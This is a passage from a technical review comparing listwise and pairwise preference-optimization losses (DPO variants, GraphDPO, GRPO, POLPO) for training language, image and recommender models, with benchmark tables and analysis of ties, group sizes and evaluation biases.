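Zhao and colleagues' own NDCG loss has the highest average win rate on both models. It averages 80.85% on Mistral-7B and 60.2% on Qwen2-0.5B, compared with 58.7% for all-pairs DPO on Qwen2-0.5B. On Mistral-7B, it leads LiPO-λ by only 0.14 points, and all-pairs DPO scores higher on both the pair-preference model and ArmoRM evaluations. Zhao and colleagues also chose the temperature of their loss by comparing win rates, and DPO has no equivalent setting to tune.

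Response length may explain part of the GPT-4 results. The Mistral-7B models trained with best-versus-rest DPO, LiPO-λ and two versions of the NDCG loss wrote AlpacaEval responses that were 4% to 22% longer than those from all-pairs DPO, and their win rates were between 85.8% and 87.5%. The DPO-PL and hinge-loss models wrote responses within 3% of the all-pairs length and won about 83%, as all-pairs DPO did. The second version of the NDCG loss gives the most reason to suspect an effect of length, because its responses were the longest and it won 85.8% on AlpacaEval but only 74.6% when scored by ArmoRM, almost nine points less than all-pairs DPO. Longer responses could be better ones, but a judge biased toward length would produce the same pattern.

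These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The published version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also reports that the NDCG loss beats earlier pairwise and list-based methods, and that losses of this kind improve ranking accuracy more than Bradley-Terry losses do. Ranking accuracy measures whether the model's implicit rewards put existing responses in the right order, and a model could improve at that without writing better responses.

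In both papers, the proposed loss outperformed the losses it was compared with. This is common when researchers test their own methods, even if they try to be fair, because they know best how to make those methods work. The comparison between DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO is less vulnerable to this bias, since neither team invented either loss.

### Mathematics and code

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested GraphDPO, which leaves out comparisons between tied responses, on newer four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They used elementary word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming tasks (APPS). These tests need no AI judge, because software can check an answer or run a program. The model being trained wrote eight responses to each prompt. The table gives accuracy and standard deviation across training runs.

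| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst DPO | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 | 68.84 ± 0.37 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |

Liu, Sun and colleagues label the second row PRO, but they describe it as GraphDPO without its treatment of ties, which makes it essentially DPO-PL. The table has no row for all-pairs DPO, so the difference between the first two rows reflects both the additional responses and the change of loss. Together, the two changes add only 1.8 points on GSM8K, with no clear gain on the other two benchmarks.

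Ties are probably the reason. Answers to mathematics problems are either right or wrong, so every list of eight contains ties, which DPO-PL has to order arbitrarily. In a separate GSM8K experiment with lists of only two responses, GraphDPO and DPO-PL were identical except on ties, yet GraphDPO reached 88.8% and DPO-PL 86.7%. The starting model already answered 81% of the test questions correctly. If it was about as accurate on the training questions, at least two thirds of the pairs would have been ties at first. DPO-PL learns from all of these ties, although their order is pure noise. The experiment used one training run per loss, so part of the gap could be chance.

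With four responses, GraphDPO rose to 92.0% and DPO-PL to 88.3%. With eight, they reached 92.4% and 88.7%. Most of the improvement again came from the first two extra responses.

All-pairs DPO can also leave out ties, but Liu, Sun and colleagues don't report results for that version. LiPO-λ is the closest substitute in the table. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, its original formula gives tied pairs no weight and all other pairs the same score factor, so it differs from all-pairs DPO without ties only in its position factor. GraphDPO beats LiPO-λ by between two and four points, which suggests that GraphDPO has some advantage beyond ignoring ties. However, Liu, Sun and colleagues describe LiPO as putting tied responses in a strict order, so their implementation may differ from the original formula.

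They also argue that GraphDPO benefits from lists with more levels. On APPS, where a program can pass only some of its tests, they grouped 400 test problems by how many different scores the starting model's eight programs for each problem received. GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points for the group labeled "2 layers", 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more.

This doesn't show that the loss makes good use of the extra levels, because the comparison includes no other loss. The groups also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The paper reports that only 188 of the 400 problems (47%) had two or more levels. But the "2 layers" group contains 329 problems, so it must include more than 200 on which all eight programs received the same score. Some of these were presumably too easy to improve on and others too hard. The group with four or more levels has only 13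 problems.

### Images and recommendations

The clearest claim in favor of the Plackett-Luce loss comes from image generation. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (ICLR 2026) introduces Diffusion-LPO, a version of DPO-PL for text-to-image models. The paper reports that Diffusion-LPO consistently beats pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with human preferences in image generation, image editing and personalization.

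Diffusion-LPO builds its rankings by combining users' feedback on images with the same caption. If one judgment puts image A above B and another puts B above C, the combined list also puts A above C, even if no one compared them directly. A pairwise method trained on the original judgments would lack that comparison. The benefit could come from these added comparisons instead of the loss, and the right way to test this would be to train DPO on all pairs from the combined lists.

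For recommendations, Zhu, Steck and colleagues report that Mult-DPO outperforms several DPO-based methods on general and conversational benchmarks. Their data only separate the items a user liked from the rest, so the result is evidence about handling ties, not about fitting a complete ranking. A list-based loss also suits recommenders better than chatbots, because it trains a model to rank a list and a recommender has to put a whole catalog of items in a good order. A chatbot shows the user only one response, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

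## Does the problem remain when responses are scored in groups during training?

DPO and DPO-PL learn from lists collected before training. Developers of reasoning models often score responses during training instead. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and an update makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then writes new responses. Most of the losses from splitting rankings don't arise here, because the update uses the scores directly instead of converting them to rankings or pairs. Rankings become useful again when only the order of the scores is reliable, or when several checkers disagree.

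### How GRPO uses a group

The main method that scores responses in groups is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning models. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. A program scored each answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and it also rewarded the correct format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

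GRPO converts the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ in a group into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage raises a response's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the advantage's size. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second model to predict the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean score. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much one round of updates can change each response's probability, and it penalizes divergence from a reference model.

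| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantages | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Graded scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Advantages | 1.31 | 0.26 | −0.09 | −1.49 |

The first group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It has only two tiers, so there is little order to lose, and GRPO, unlike DPO-PL, doesn't require an arbitrary order among tied responses. The second group has a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.286. The gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, and the advantages preserve that ratio.

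However, GRPO's advantages reflect only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Liu, Qin and colleagues criticized DPO-PL for treating these two lists alike, and GRPO has the same fault. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. The top response's advantage would then be 0.49 in the first list and 0.01 in the second.

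### The pairs inside the average

GRPO never forms pairs, but its update is equal to a sum over them. A response's score minus the group mean is the average of its score differences from every response in the group. Leaving aside clipping and the reference penalty, this gives

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)=\frac{1}{G^2\,\text{std}(r)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big).$$

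Each pair raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, as in DPO, with a weight proportional to the score gap. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when scores are only right or wrong, GRPO and DPO combine the same pairwise terms with different positive weights. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a type of estimator whose standard example averages a function over every pair in a sample.

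This doesn't bring back the problem of dependence, because GRPO estimates which changes would raise the average score rather than modeling the probability of a ranking. An average over pairs is valid even when the pairs are dependent. GRPO also uses every pair with different scores. With one trustworthy checker, it still loses the absolute size of the score gaps but avoids the other three losses.

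A DPO pair loses influence as the model's implicit rewards come to agree with the judge, but GRPO's weights depend only on the scores. The training signal in GRPO therefore disappears when the model's new responses all score the same.

### Are two responses enough?

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) run GRPO with groups of two, so each group is a single pair. The advantages are 1 and −1 if one answer is right and the other wrong, and zero if both are right or both are wrong. They argue that this is DPO with freshly sampled responses, and that a group is useful because it supplies contrasts, not because it measures the average score accurately.

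If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a correct answer in a group of two has an average advantage of $1-p$, because its advantage is 1 when the other answer is wrong and 0 when the other is also correct. A wrong answer has an average advantage of $-p$. In very large groups, both averages are divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Moving from groups of two to very large groups therefore increases the weight of a question at $p=0.1$, relative to one at $p=0.5$, by a factor of 1.67.

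Wu, Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training with groups of two responses achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of 16, using one eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. Groups of 16 had higher average accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the smaller models, but their mean lead over all 25 was only about one point.

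Small groups waste more responses. When the model is right 10% of the time, all the answers agree in 82% of groups of two, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16, and these groups teach it nothing. But groups of two are also cheaper. A simple calculation compares them for the same total number of responses, assuming that noise dominates the gradients, that it is independent between responses, and that the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. The efficiency of groups of $G$, relative to very large groups, is then

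$$\frac{G-1}{G},$$

or 50% for two responses, 88% for eight and 94% for 16. Groups of two therefore need almost twice as many responses as groups of 16 for equal precision, while going beyond eight gains little. Differences between prompts should narrow this gap, because smaller groups cover more prompts. Wu, Ma and colleagues also tried replacing groups without a contrast. On the MATH dataset, groups of two then outperformed ordinary groups of 16 in less time.

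These results concern right-or-wrong scores. A group of two has a further disadvantage when scores are graded. The standard formula turns any two different scores into advantages of 1 and −1, so 0.51 against 0.50 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.1. The size of the gap is lost, as it is in ordinary DPO. A group needs at least three responses for the advantages to reflect that one gap is larger than another.

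### What larger groups add

In most experiments, the benefit of adding responses to a group shrinks quickly. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions using search, groups of three scored 0.9 points below groups of five. Groups of eight scored only 0.1 points above groups of five and took 46% more time. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 1.0% from increasing the group from five to eight, and another 0.2% from doubling it to 16. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, reports average scores of 63.4%, 63.3% and 63.5% with groups of 4, 8 and 32.

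Larger groups can still help. *C-GRPO* (2026) compares groups of eight and 32 on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with three training runs for each. The model scored 88.5 ± 0.3% with groups of 32 and 86.1 ± 0.4% with groups of eight, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Very small groups can also make training less steady. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found more fluctuation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of two than with groups of four or eight.

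Much of the benefit probably comes from having fewer groups in which every response gets the same score. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) tests a way to learn from such groups when training robots, using 512 attempts per update regardless of group size. The method helped most with groups of eight and made almost no difference with groups of 32, where attempts rarely all succeed or all fail.

Researchers disagree about whether the best group size depends on the computing budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of four to 32 on seven-billion-parameter models and found that small groups were better on a low budget and large groups on a high one. Zhou and colleagues derived a best size that depends only on the training data and the model's architecture, and reported experiments that support it. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, a larger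 group provides more comparisons between right and wrong responses but doesn't rank them any more finely.

### When only the order is reliable

Sometimes a score gives little information beyond which response is better. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) argue that this is common when models act over many steps, because their scores can be noisy and hard to compare between tasks.

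They assume that only the ranking of a batch of $N$ responses is known. They look for a model that makes this ranking likely while staying close to the starting model, by maximizing the average log-probability of the ranking minus $N$ times the KL divergence between the two models. If the ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model and $N=2$, this objective is the same as DPO's.

GRPO comes from a different choice in the same framework. We observe only which response was preferred, and we weight each response by the exponential of its score. The exact update compares a response's score with the logarithm of the total weight. Replacing that logarithm with the average score gives GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. But this replacement turns the objective into an upper bound, and maximizing that bound isn't guaranteed to maximize the original objective. So although GRPO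 with two responses pushes in the same direction as DPO, their objectives differ.

de Vries and colleagues show the tradeoff between scores and order with simple choice problems. In one, the best option has an average reward of 10, while a distractor averages zero but varies much more. As the variation grows, the distractor wins almost half of the comparisons, so methods that use only the order can no longer tell which option is better. GRPO kept choosing the best option as long as they lowered its learning rate. In another problem, where rewards were occasionally enormous, GRPO failed to find the best option and the order-based methods remained stable.

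De Vries and colleagues' own method stores recent responses, draws small batches from them and trains the model to imitate the top few in each, rather than fitting a Plackett-Luce ranking. On the puzzle game Sokoban, imitating the top one or two of five worked about as well as GRPO and PPO. Imitating the top three failed after reaching a success rate of about 40%, because batches with fewer than three successes made the model imitate failures. On Search-R1, a question-answering test, the method scored 35.46%, against published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO, though de Vries and colleagues claim only to have matched these baselines. Neither experiment tests whether a Plackett-Luce loss is better than a pairwise one.

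### When several checkers disagree

A program may have to pass several tests, and different programs may pass different ones. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares responses without combining the tests into one score. One response beats another only by Pareto dominance, which means passing every test the other passes and at least one more.

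Suppose there are three tests, and program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A is better than C because it passes the same test and one more, but B can't be ranked against either because it passes a test they fail and fails the ones they pass. If GRPO rewards only programs that pass every test, all three score zero and there is no training signal. If it rewards the share of tests passed, A gets an advantage of 1.41 and B and C each get −0.71, even though B passes a test that A fails.

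The proposed method, POLPO, adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every ranking that agrees with the known comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the only known comparison is that A beats C. The rankings that agree with it are A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C, and their total probability is 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.229, or 0.8. This equals the probability that A beats C when only those two are compared, so B has no effect. POLPO is the same as DPO when there is one comparison, but when there are several it accounts for the dependence between them, as DPO-PL does.

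A high average score can hide failure on a single test. In one small programming task, the program had to give special outputs for multiples of 3, multiples of 11 and multiples of both, and each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with the average score passed 98% of the tests on average, but it had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only input divisible by both numbers. POLPO had a 99.28% chance of passing that test.

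Yamashita and colleagues also trained language models on programming (MBPP and APPS) and on instructions with several requirements (IFM5 and MulDimIF). The table shows the percentage of responses that met every requirement, with standard deviations over three training runs where available. The pairwise method applies DPO to every pair in which one response dominates the other.

| Task | POLPO | Pairwise DPO | GraphDPO | GRPO, complete success | GRPO, share passed |
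|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 0.6B model | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 41.27 ± 1.42 | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 42.47 ± 0.64 |
| MBPP, 4B model | 67.93 ± 0.83 | 66.27 ± 0.76 | 65.87 ± 0.99 | 66.53 ± 0.31 | 66.60 ± 0.53 |
| APPS, one run | 25.90 | 21.70 | 21.80 | 23.60 | 23.30 |
| IFM5 | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| MulDimIF | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |

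POLPO and pairwise DPO use the same rule for comparing responses, so the gap between them is evidence about the effect of ignoring the dependence between pairs. POLPO leads on all five rows, by as much as five points on MBPP but only 0.3 on IFM5. Dependence may matter more in partial orders than in complete rankings, since pairs from a partial order can bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the APPS result comes from one run.

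POLPO's lead over GRPO seems to require both the Plackett-Luce loss and Pareto comparisons. When POLPO instead ranked programs by the share of tests passed, the smaller model scored 42.00% on MBPP, no better than GRPO did using the same measure. Adding Pareto comparisons to GRPO's update didn't help either; the score was 40.53%.

POLPO added less than 0.1% to training time in the programming experiments. Its main weakness is that it learns from a pair of responses only when one beats the other on at least one test and loses on none. If every response in a group passes a test that all the others fail, no response dominates another and the group provides no signal. GRPO can still learn from such a group if the responses pass different numbers of tests, but only by weighting every test equally.
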